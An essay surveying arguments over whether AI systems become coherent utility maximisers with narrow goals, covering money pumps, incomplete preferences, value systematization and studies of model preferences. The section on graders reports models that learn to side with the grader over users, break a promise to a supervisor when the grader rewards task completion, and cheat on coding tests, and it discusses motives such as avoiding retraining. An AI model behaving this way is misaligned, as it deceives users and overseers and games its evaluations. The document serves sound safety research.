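Some writers have argued that advanced AI will be dangerous because it will be coherent. As Thornley summarises the argument, agents that don't maximise expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and no better in any other. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid such strategies, so they will maximise expected utility, which makes them likely to seek power and resist shutdown.

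The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates the objection with a creature that only twitches on the ground. We can give it a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it actually does in each situation and 0 to anything else. The creature then maximises its utility perfectly, but it is unlikely to seek power.

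The same move can excuse what looks like a money pump. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she started, but she may have wanted a holiday. The dean's recruit may have wanted to hold each contract in turn. Gustafsson tries to block such excuses by treating two outcomes as different only if a rational person could care about the difference. Money pumps then depend on a view about what it is reasonable to want, which the axioms don't supply.

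Shah's objection also makes it harder to connect coherence with breadth. The twitching creature's utility function picks out one complete history of the world, and we could describe this as one goal or as thousands of goals about particular twitches.

Grace accepts that a coherent agent could in principle do anything but replies that we want to know what AI systems will probably do. A pressure can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. Grace also argues that coherence depends on what an agent wants as well as what it does. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one happy to stay there and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both couples are doing the same thing, but only the second have a reason to change what they are doing.

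In another of Grace's examples, an AI assistant agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week and then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7. It then saves $1 by switching to one that only works in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a worse membership than the one it could have had for $5. If the assistant wants its user to have both money and a good membership, but weighs them differently in each decision, it has a reason to settle on one set of weights. An outsider could instead suppose that it just likes agreeing to things.

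Grace expects that agents under pressure to be coherent will mostly end up like their old selves but less conflicted. Suppose a creature is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. It will probably come to value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones, and so will still value both colours. It is much less likely to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. If Grace is right, this pressure makes an agent like the undecided one more like the price-list agent, not more like the apple agent.

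Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent would change only if it could notice its inconsistency, stood to lose enough to make the problem a priority, cared about that loss, and could alter its own preferences. Grace points out that people still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

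Richard Ngo, commenting on Grace's essay, raised the deeper objection that nobody can yet explain what it means for a real agent to have a utility function inside it. He compared utility to the health points of game characters, who die when their points reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress. If Ngo is right, the pressure Grace describes could still exist, but it would be hard to predict how an AI system would change in response.

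Shah largely agreed with Grace about agents that already care about something. He had meant that an agent's intelligence alone doesn't show that it cares about anything. They therefore disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest.

Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* offers a test that connects goals with legibility. Under this test, a system has a goal if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as an agent that maximises expected utility. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the twitching creature's behaviour. Adding a utility function and a model of the world would lengthen the program without improving its predictions.

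The price-list agent would pass this test. A record of its purchases at a thousand markets would be long, but its five values would predict them all. A broader goal takes longer to write down, but it still counts as a goal if it predicts what the agent does and is shorter than a record of that behavior.

Shah replied that some of his relatives can best predict their laptops by treating them as if they had goals, but that this doesn't make the laptops dangerous. The test also has the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, that favoring simpler explanations does little to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

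### Agents that leave some choices open

Thornley rejects the argument at an earlier step. No theorem shows that agents are liable to follow dominated strategies unless they maximise expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about such strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

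The remaining arguments are money pumps, which rest on assumptions of their own. Completeness matters most because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume it. It is also the axiom that people with many values are most likely to violate. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, note that anyone who thinks the values of two goods can't be compared has incomplete preferences, and that such preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life.

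The undecided agent can't compare a book with a blanket, even when an apple comes with the book. If it has a book and an apple and someone offers a blanket for both, it may accept because it has no preference. If the trader then offers the book alone for the blanket, it may accept again, and it will have lost the apple for nothing.

But the agent doesn't have to make both trades. Thornley suggests that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it had traded a book and an apple for a blanket, it would then refuse to trade the blanket for the book alone. It loses nothing by refusing, because it doesn't prefer the book to the blanket. Thornley shows that an agent with this policy is safe from every money pump for completeness. If its preferences are transitive and it knows what trades are coming, it also never has to act against its preferences.

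Gustafsson thinks a rational agent should consider only what it can still get. The agent can no longer get the book with the apple, so that option shouldn't affect its choice between the book alone and the blanket. On this view, the agent's mistake was the first trade, which risked a loss without offering anything it preferred. A careful agent would refuse that trade, but Gustafsson has a money pump for careful agents too.

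Suppose the undecided agent can't compare a book with a blanket even when either comes with an apple or two. It has a book and two apples, and it knows it will get the following offers until it accepts one.

| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A book and one apple | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | A book | It gets offer 3 |
| 3 | A blanket and one apple | It gets offer 4 |
| 4 | A blanket | It keeps the book and two apples |

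At offer 4 it might choose either option. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks leaving it with a blanket and no apple, which is worse than what offer 3 would give it, and can't lead to anything it prefers. So it would accept offer 3. This means that at offer 2 it is really choosing between only a book and a blanket with an apple, and it might choose either. Because refusing offer 1 therefore risks leaving it with only a book, it accepts offer 1 and gives up an apple, although it could have kept both by refusing every offer.

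Thornley's policy would prevent this loss. An agent that had turned down a blanket with an apple would not accept a blanket alone, and the same would hold for the book. It could therefore safely refuse the first offer. The disagreement is about whether an agent may take its past choices into account.

Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, whereas Thornley asks what advanced AI systems will do. Even if Gustafsson is right that a perfectly rational agent would ignore the past, a developer could give an AI system Thornley's policy to protect it from losses from money pumps. So money pumps are weak evidence that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences.

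The policy does make agents less legible. Suppose two undecided agents each have a blanket, and someone offers each of them a book for it. The one that gave up a book and an apple to get its blanket has to refuse, but the one that found its blanket in the street may accept. An observer who hadn't seen how they got their blankets couldn't explain the difference.

### An agent as a committee

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes agents with incomplete preferences as committees. Suppose someone won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or vice versa, but would swap either for a pizza with both. She acts like a committee of two, in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can veto any change. Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences that don't go in circles, as long as there are finitely many options.

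The number of committee members depends on how undecided the agent is, not on how many things it values. If the undecided agent would never accept less of one good in return for more of another, it is a committee of five, with one member for each good. The price-list agent also values five goods, but it is a committee of one. Grace's creature, which can't decide whether a red ball is worth ten blue ones or fifteen, is a committee of two, and both members value both colours.

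No trader can lead such a committee through a circle of trades, but the committee can get stuck, like Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulated firm, which rejected any change that harmed one of its goals. Wentworth thought that getting stuck needn't involve any loss. He changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, which argues that the members could do better by making a deal. In their example, David and John share a pizza and rate the toppings as follows.

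| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. If each gave up his veto, they would have mushroom less often and pepperoni more often.

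The deal has to be fair to both. Suppose that in a year they could replace mushroom with anchovy on 20 evenings and anchovy with pepperoni on 40 others. If both gave up their vetoes, John would gain 60 points and David would gain nothing, because they would have anchovy, his favourite of the three, less often. So John gives up his veto, and they toss a coin to decide whether David gives up his. On average, they have anchovy as often as before, mushroom on 20 fewer evenings and pepperoni on 20 more. Each can expect to gain 20 points.

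Wentworth and Lorell argue that committees have a reason to keep making such deals until their preferences fit a single utility function. Doing so makes a committee more coherent but doesn't necessarily narrow its goals, since the deal gives both David and John more of what they like.

They also acknowledge some weaknesses in their argument. David and John might not agree to the deal if they had different beliefs about which offers they would get. The argument also assumes that they think ahead when they make the deal but not when they trade.

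An agent that thinks ahead and remembers its choices may not need a deal. It can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, because it has no preference against either trade. If it starts with pepperoni and trades it for anchovy, it can refuse to trade the anchovy for mushroom, which it likes less than the pepperoni it gave up.

Sami Petersen (2023) generalises this point in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proving that an agent can have incomplete preferences without ever accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain. The proof uses a rule similar to Thornley's, under which the agent looks ahead and avoids plans that are worse than ones it could have chosen earlier. The proof also covers many cases in which the agent is uncertain about what will happen.

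If such an agent remembers every option it has turned down, its past choices might gradually commit it to a complete ranking. Petersen responds with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. If it picks the hay at random and sets off, we can predict where it will end up, but it is only carrying out its plan and still doesn't prefer hay to water. In practice, options the agent had never imagined could close some of the gaps in its preferences, but Petersen proves that others will remain however many choices it makes.

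### Is coherence worth the trouble?

A money pump is dangerous only if someone is likely to offer the right trades. The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that AI systems would gain enough from complete protection against money pumps for it to be worthwhile.

One of his examples is a company board that decides by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Its preferences are circular even though none of its members' are. Many boards still decide this way despite fierce competition between companies, so either the risk of exploitation is small or voting has advantages that outweigh it.

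A committee whose members all have vetoes can fail to agree on any plan, and a board that votes can prefer plan A to B, B to C, and C to A. They could avoid both problems by adding up the members' scores for each plan, but they would first have to agree on how much a point from Alice counts compared with a point from Bob. An agent with several values faces the same problem when it decides how much of one value to give up for another.

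Bales also points out that people could exploit even a coherent AI system by lying to it or threatening it. The effort to make its preferences consistent might be better spent on teaching it to recognise fraud. An agent that describes the world in enough detail also can't calculate the expected utility of all its options in any reasonable time, so it has to approximate.

Coherence may also be harder for agents that care about more things. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. This may be because people notice more differences between their options and have preferences about more of them, which gives them more ways to be inconsistent. An agent that finds its values hard to reconcile could use rough exchange rates between them or tolerate some inconsistency. It could also drop some values or come to treat several as cases of one, but the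 axioms don't require it to.

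## Would training or reflection reduce an AI's many values to a few?

Richard Ngo's essay *Value systematization* describes one way an agent might come to have fewer values. In value systematization, an agent starts to treat its existing values as special cases of fewer, simpler ones with wider scope. Scientists do something similar with beliefs. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, made Newton's laws a special case.

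A girl who wants to win at chess, football and cards may grow up to want great achievements of any kind. Her goal is narrower in that she has one desire instead of three, but its scope has grown from a few games to her whole life. Ngo worries about this wider scope in AI. A system that wants something everywhere and for all time has far more use for power over the world than one that only wants to finish today's task.

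Ngo thinks two pressures compete when an agent's values change. Simplicity favours a few values that cover many cases, and conservatism favours keeping the values the agent already has. Utilitarians, who care mainly about welfare, give simplicity far more weight than most people do. Other people simplify their values only partly. According to moral foundations theory in psychology, morality has five bases, including avoiding harm. Ngo thinks many Westerners have come to see the other four mostly as means of preventing harm, which makes them less likely to condemn an act that breaks a taboo but hurts nobody.

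People don't simplify all their values. They rarely try to bring their tastes in food under one principle, and one reader of the essay suggested that even in morality, mainly educated modern Westerners try to do this. Ngo warns against relying too heavily on human morality as a guide, and expects that AI systems may simplify their values much less than people do.

He nevertheless gives several examples of what an AI might do with the values it picks up early in training.

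| Early values | What might replace them |
|---|---|
| Forming emotional connections with people, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
| Curiosity, getting more tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality, coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience, human morality | Doing what people would want in ideal circumstances |

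Many people would welcome the last two changes, but the first two are dangerous because the AI's many values had been a safeguard. Ngo expects an AI's early behaviour to be mostly acceptable, since seizing power would conflict with its obedience, its honesty and much else that it cares about. Once it cares mainly about influence, it has a reason to be honest only when honesty helps it gain or keep influence.

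Values can also become more specific, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI values acquiring resources, and its developers then train it further on tasks where money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn as much reward as valuing resources in general, so if money is the simpler idea, the AI may come to value only money. People do this too, as when someone who cares about friendship in general comes to care mostly about a few particular friends.

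Concretization narrows a goal's scope and systematization widens it, but both can leave an agent with fewer values. Imagine an AI with six values that are equally complicated to represent. If five of them merge into one value as simple as each of the originals, the sixth goes from a sixth of the total complexity to half of it, so dropping it would simplify the whole set proportionally much more. Concretization might also make an AI safer. An AI that behaves well only to get a chance to pursue some hidden aim has to represent both the aim and the plan for reaching it. If the aim hardly ever affects what the AI does, training might replace both with a simpler desire to behave well.

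### Where the pressure to simplify might come from

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the strengths of the network's connections, called weights. Networks trained this way tend to learn simple solutions even when complicated ones fit the training data equally well, which is known as simplicity bias. Developers often strengthen this bias with regularization, which penalises complexity. One common form, weight decay, penalises large weights.

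Simplicity bias may explain grokking. A network learning arithmetic might memorise the sums in its training data and get new ones wrong. If training continues long after it seems to have stopped helping, the network can suddenly start getting new sums right, apparently because it has replaced its memorised answers with a general method. Ngo describes value systematization as "grokking values".

However, a penalty on weights can favour keeping more values. Suppose a network scores answers by how honest and how kind they are, and in training every good answer is equally honest and kind. To give such an answer 2 points, it could put a weight of 2 on honesty and 0 on kindness, or 1 on each. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 for the first option and 2 for the second, so it favours keeping both values. Ngo acknowledges this kind of problem and would prefer to measure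 simplicity by a network's circuits, the parts that work together to produce a particular behaviour.

Training can also replace simple solutions with complicated ones. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that reinforcement learning will begin with simple policies that perform badly and move to more complex ones that perform better. In a test on a small grid world, the policy's measured complexity rose as its performance improved in sudden steps. But a policy is a way of acting, and complicated behaviour can serve a simple goal, such as checkmate in chess. Ngo notes that an AI with simpler values may need more complicated strategies to pursue them, so simplifying its values might not make the whole system simpler.

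The AI's own reasoning could also help reduce its many values to a few. A model might think through a conflict between two of its goals, and further training could then build its conclusion into the weights, so that it no longer has to reason through the conflict. Ngo calls this distilling. A model could even work out which new value would best unify its old ones and try to steer its training so that it acquires that value.

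Ngo suggests one way that legibility could trade off directly against breadth. Developers might reward an AI for accurately describing its intentions before it starts a task, and the AI could then come to favour intentions that it can describe and justify quickly. The demand for legible goals would make the goals themselves simpler, much as people in Nguyen's examples of value capture came to care about whatever their institutions could count. Nobody has shown that this happens in AI systems, and developers could reduce the risk by accepting long descriptions.

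Neural networks have their own sources of conservatism about values. Gradient descent takes small steps, so a network's representation of its values will normally change slowly. Earlier layers can be harder to change than later ones, which would protect any values stored in the earlier layers. Developers also have reason to avoid sudden changes, because a model whose core motives kept shifting would be unreliable.

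### Why give up values one already has?

A commenter on Ngo's essay doubted that an agent would ever want to simplify its values. If an agent cares about honesty, kindness and loyalty for their own sake, discovering a single principle that explains all three gives it no reason to care about the principle instead. It might use the principle as a shortcut when it has to decide quickly, but it would keep checking that the shortcut served those values. The principle would replace them only if the agent's desire for simplicity outweighed all three together, which the commenter saw no reason to expect. The commenter also objected that simplicity bias in training can't explain the human cases, because people mostly unify their values by doing moral philosophy.

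Ngo replied that values are often too poorly defined for an agent to simply keep them. For example, someone may believe that it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one, that it is wrong to push one person in front of the trolley to save the five, and that it makes no moral difference whether one kills by hand or with a lever. These beliefs conflict, and Ngo expects a highly capable mind to notice when parts of its thinking don't make sense and correct them.

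This is a good reason for a vague agent to change, but not for a broad one to become narrow. The price-list agent has already settled its exchange rates, so Ngo's reply gives it no reason to change.

Another disagreement was whether a higher-level value replaces the values below it or only summarises them. The commenter imagined an agent that cares about two people, Alice and Bob, and has become involved in world politics. It can't work out how every decision will affect them, so it tries to improve the economy, which usually helps them both. It may think about the economy all day, but it still cares only about Alice and Bob. On this view, people who start with particular attachments and end up as utilitarians have made a kind of mistake, because they have forgotten that the general aim was only a means.

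Ngo agreed that such forgetting is probably part of the explanation but thought that new concepts also change old ones. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed up with their religious beliefs, that animals were well fitted to their surroundings. After Darwin, they understood that this idea had never been clear, rather than just having a convenient summary of it. Similarly, students who acquire strong political beliefs may start to feel differently about friends on the other side. The commenter conceded this about people but replied that someone who wants a gear to turn once a minute can learn what the whole machine does without wanting anything different from the gear.

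An observer could tell these two kinds of agent apart only when the summary and the original values conflict. If a policy would enrich the country but ruin Alice and Bob, an agent that had summarised its values would oppose the policy, and one that had replaced them with the summary would support it. Until such a case comes up, both look like agents with the single goal of economic growth.

The commenter also described a way for an agent to lose values without simplifying the rest. If the others always outweigh one value, the agent can save effort by deleting it without changing its behavior. This is safe only while circumstances stay the same, because the deleted value might have been decisive in a situation the agent hasn't met yet.

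A different reader suggested that agents could settle conflicts by making exceptions instead of adopting a new principle. When someone's rules against lying and hurting people conflict, they can decide that kindness takes priority in that sort of case. These decisions accumulate and change what the two rules mean. Experts seem to learn this way. A chess beginner memorises how much each piece is worth, and a strong player knows so many exceptions that the original values hardly matter. Somebody else objected that chess players do have one simple goal, which is to win. The reader answered that the learning process needs only a sense that one choice was better than another, whether it comes from winning a game or from looking back on a decision.

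Exceptions preserve breadth but make a goal longer to state. They may still suit AI systems better than people because, as Ngo himself says, artificial networks have much more capacity and data than human brains, so they probably need simplicity less.

### Could an AI's values stay messy?

Some researchers expect AI systems to keep many separate motives. Under shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, training builds a collection of "shards", each of which influences decisions in the kinds of situation where it once led to reward. An assistant might have separate shards that respond to upset users, failing code and requests for secrets. The system's behaviour depends on which shards are active and how their competing influences balance out, much as with the committee in the last section.

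Ngo finds this picture broadly plausible but denies that it is reassuring. Bargaining can produce a coalition that leaves some shards with almost no influence. A man who deeply values honesty might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and begin to lie whenever it helps. Having many other values before the change would not have protected his honesty.

Messy values would not necessarily be safe even if they lasted. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, expect an AI to end up with complicated preferences that nobody can predict, rather than narrow goals. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants and produced creatures who like sweet things so much that they invented sweeteners with no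 calories. An AI with a hundred odd preferences could be as dangerous as a paperclip maximiser if keeping people alive and free wasn't the best way to satisfy any of them. How many values an AI will have is therefore partly a separate question from how dangerous it will be.

Ngo is also sceptical that AI systems will come to maximise something trivial, such as paperclips or, in a version associated with Yudkowsky, tiny molecular squiggles. For that to happen, an AI would have to start with goals related to its training and keep simplifying them until they had nothing to do with the originals. Its earlier self would find the resulting goals alien, and even a moderately conservative agent would resist the change.

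Squiggles are also not obviously the simplest thing to value, because how simple a value is depends on the concepts an agent already has. Describing a wedding in terms of atoms would take an enormous amount of text, but anyone who knows what a wedding is can refer to one in a word. A superintelligent AI would presumably still have concepts at many levels, from molecules to people and societies. Ngo therefore thinks that "maximise power" could be about as simple for it as "maximise squiggles", and that "maximise human flourishing" might not be much more complicated.

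When he imagines a reader asking whether all this is very speculative, his answer is yes.

### Do models come to care about their grader?

The best evidence so far concerns one simple aim that training might encourage, which is to do whatever scores well. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. A model could learn to be honest in one kind of task, thorough in another and brief in a third. It could also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this second tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

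A reward-seeker's goal is easy to state but hard to infer. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker acts exactly like a model that cares about the developers' wishes. Telling a model that its grader rewards something else does not reliably reveal the difference, because capable models often recognise this as a test. When researchers tried it, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified the conflict as a test and sided with the user.

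The researchers instead changed what the models believed by training them on thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. In one set, OpenAI's grader gave higher marks to code that used list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. A second copy of the same model was trained on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what users preferred, never how AI models behaved, so that the models would have no behavior to imitate.

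The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't − rate when users want them and the grader doesn't.

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The two parties must be opposed, because in early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and began using them.

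The researchers used log-odds instead of percentages for their main results, because a model that already uses comprehensions 90 per cent of the time can't increase its use by much. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 90 per cent equals a rise from 90 to 98.8, since each multiplies the odds by nine.

To check the method, they trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the company's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's largest gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

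They then applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training, none of which had received safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law as training progressed. The gaps between other pairs of parties changed comparatively little. Training therefore seems to have made the models give more weight to the grader in particular, not just to authority in general.

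Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time even before it had read any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to be dishonest. The rate fell to 9 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it thought would score well. The early model became more honest in both conditions, probably because all the documents discussed honesty and made it more salient.

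*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, gives a simpler example. A user asked a copy of the model from late in training for a random odd number, but stray text suggested a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

These results come mainly from coding tasks, where it is often obvious what a grader will check, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The researchers can't rule out that some feature of the documents made the grader more persuasive for other reasons. Safety training might also have changed the result. The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports repeating the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after this kind of training, and finding no such effect. That was one person's course project,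 but the positive result is also a single case, from one company's model, so neither is much to generalise from.

The experiment also doesn't show how many things the models value. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means, for example to avoid being retrained. A model with fifty values could therefore seek approval as a means to all of them. Growing sensitivity to the grader shows that the grader's approval has gained influence over the model's behaviour, but not that the model's other values have merged or disappeared.

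### Why varied training might favour one strategy

Reward-seeking has an advantage over more specific motives because it can be useful in any task with a grader. Suppose a model makes a million attempts during training and, in one of every 1,000, tries to guess what the grader will reward. It practises guessing 1,000 times, however many kinds of task there are. If there is only one kind, it practises its task-specific method 999,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 10,000 kinds, it practises each specific method only about 100 times.

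*Physics of RL* models this idea mathematically. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. The system uses an approach more often when that approach gets more reward, improves at whichever approach it uses, and carries some of what it learns over to similar tasks. On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more effective and the task-specific approach doesn't improve too fast, or if it improves quickly enough to catch up. With more kinds of task, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start. For each tenfold drop in its initial frequency, the number of tasks must be multiplied by roughly the same factor.

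These results depend on reward-seeking giving an advantage on average and carrying over between tasks at least as well as specific skills do. The model also unrealistically assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker do it, and the essay presents no experiments to test the model. Readers pointed out that the model leaves out the effort of thinking about the grader, and that a system that needs all the specific skills anyway might do better to improve those. Arithmetic, like reward-seeking, helps with many different tasks, but it isn't a motive. Varied training may therefore mostly favour general abilities, with general motives spreading only where they improve performance further.

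*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026 by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more formal theory. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a way of measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and tests it on real models. The theory predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If so, training a model on a wider range of tasks, the obvious remedy when it has learned too narrow a lesson, could encourage it to rely on a single all-purpose aim. However, the theory concerns how common a trait becomes, and a common trait can exist alongside many others.

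Reward is also not the only possible all-purpose aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take a family of similar motives equally seriously, such as a model wanting to be the version that its developers choose to keep. Models with these different motives would behave much the same in training but could behave very differently afterwards. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the bad behaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like what such motives would produce.

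Ngo doubts that reward would remain an AI's final aim for long, because it is a simple goal only during training. Once no grader is scoring the AI, "get a high reward" no longer specifies what to do. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has suggested that an AI could care about the reward it would get if its current behaviour were later used for training. Ngo thinks this idea has too many unclear cases. An AI that was almost certain it was not in training would have to base its actions on what would be rewarded in a strange and unlikely world. He expects further systematization to push a reward-seeking AI towards aims that make sense with or without a grader, which would be aims about the world outside its training.

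## Are AI models becoming more coherent, and are their goals narrowing?

If training simplifies AI systems' values, as Ngo expects, newer models should have fewer of them. Researchers have mostly measured models' consistency instead. Three studies reach different conclusions about whether more capable models are more consistent, partly because each defines consistency differently. None counts a model's values, though some of their results give hints about the number.

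### Choosing between 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences fit a utility function. They put together 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had 23 models choose between two at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

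They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with an average (μ) and a variance (σ²):

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)).

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1, a houseplant has an average of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18. The averages differ by 0.6, and the square root of the summed variances, 0.36, is also 0.6. Their ratio is 1, so the model chooses the parrot with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent.

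More capable models had firmer preferences, and their choices fit a utility function more closely. They also had fewer circular preferences of the kind Gustafsson's recruit has. The largest models had them in less than 1 per cent of groups of three outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent expected from a model that chose at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as an agent that maximises expected utility would.

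Larger models were not more coherent in every way. When the researchers gave models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later, hyperbolic discounting described the larger models' choices better than the smaller models'. Agents that discount this way, like the naive gym member, can reverse their decisions, but the researchers did not test whether the models did.

These results are weak evidence about breadth, because a utility function fits the price-list agent and the apple agent equally well. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities were more similar to each other, but goals can become more similar without becoming narrower, as when two people come to share the same ten values.

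Their work on exchange rates is more relevant. They estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this preference if asked. This makes the model look like the price-list agent, whose rates outsiders can infer but the agent can't state. But the model could also have a single value, human life, that it applies unevenly across countries.

Forced choices may also create some of the coherence. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 models were asked about their preferences and allowed to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they gave one of these neutral answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Some of this may be caution learned in training. Still, a method that forces an agent to pick one of two options can't reveal that it has no settled preference.

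*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that models' answers to earlier questionnaires about values changed with the language of the prompt and the order of the questions. Asking models to choose between two options, and presenting the options in both orders, removes some of these effects, but a model might still have different preferences as a coding assistant than as a companion.

### Improving one option step by step

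The small improvement argument in the first section suggests a harder test. If an agent prefers a book to a blanket, it should also prefer a better book to the blanket. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) applied this idea to outcomes from the earlier study. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write a "ladder" of seven versions of each outcome, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. A ladder might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. The researchers kept 100 ladders after human reviewers and another AI model had checked them.

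They compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed outcomes from outside that ladder, and asked the model to choose 20 times per comparison. The model passes on strict monotonicity, their main measure, if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows how often three imaginary models choose the generator over a holiday.

| Quality of generator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
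|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 | Passes |
| Model B | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 | Fails |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Passes |

Each real model produced 3,000 such rows, from 100 ladders and 30 comparisons. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in three sizes, with and without time to reason before answering. These are the percentages of rows that passed.

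| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. The middle-sized model did best both with and without reasoning, so larger models were not reliably more coherent. The 16 model versions in the study averaged 59.5 per cent, and Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1 per cent.

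When the researchers asked models to choose directly between two steps of the same ladder, the models picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time, so their failures don't seem to come from confusion about which version is better. A model could prefer the fifth generator to the fourth and still choose the fourth over a holiday more often than it chose the fifth over the same holiday.

However, strict monotonicity is a severe test. Suppose an agent's chance of choosing the generator rises evenly from 20 per cent at the bottom of the ladder to 80 per cent at the top. If each choice were independent, random variation alone would make the agent fail the test about four times in five. The researchers reduced this problem by using a setting that makes models answer as predictably as possible, and the models' choices were usually close to unanimous. Models also mostly moved in the right direction,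 and for 95 per cent of ladders, knowing the step significantly improved predictions of new choices.

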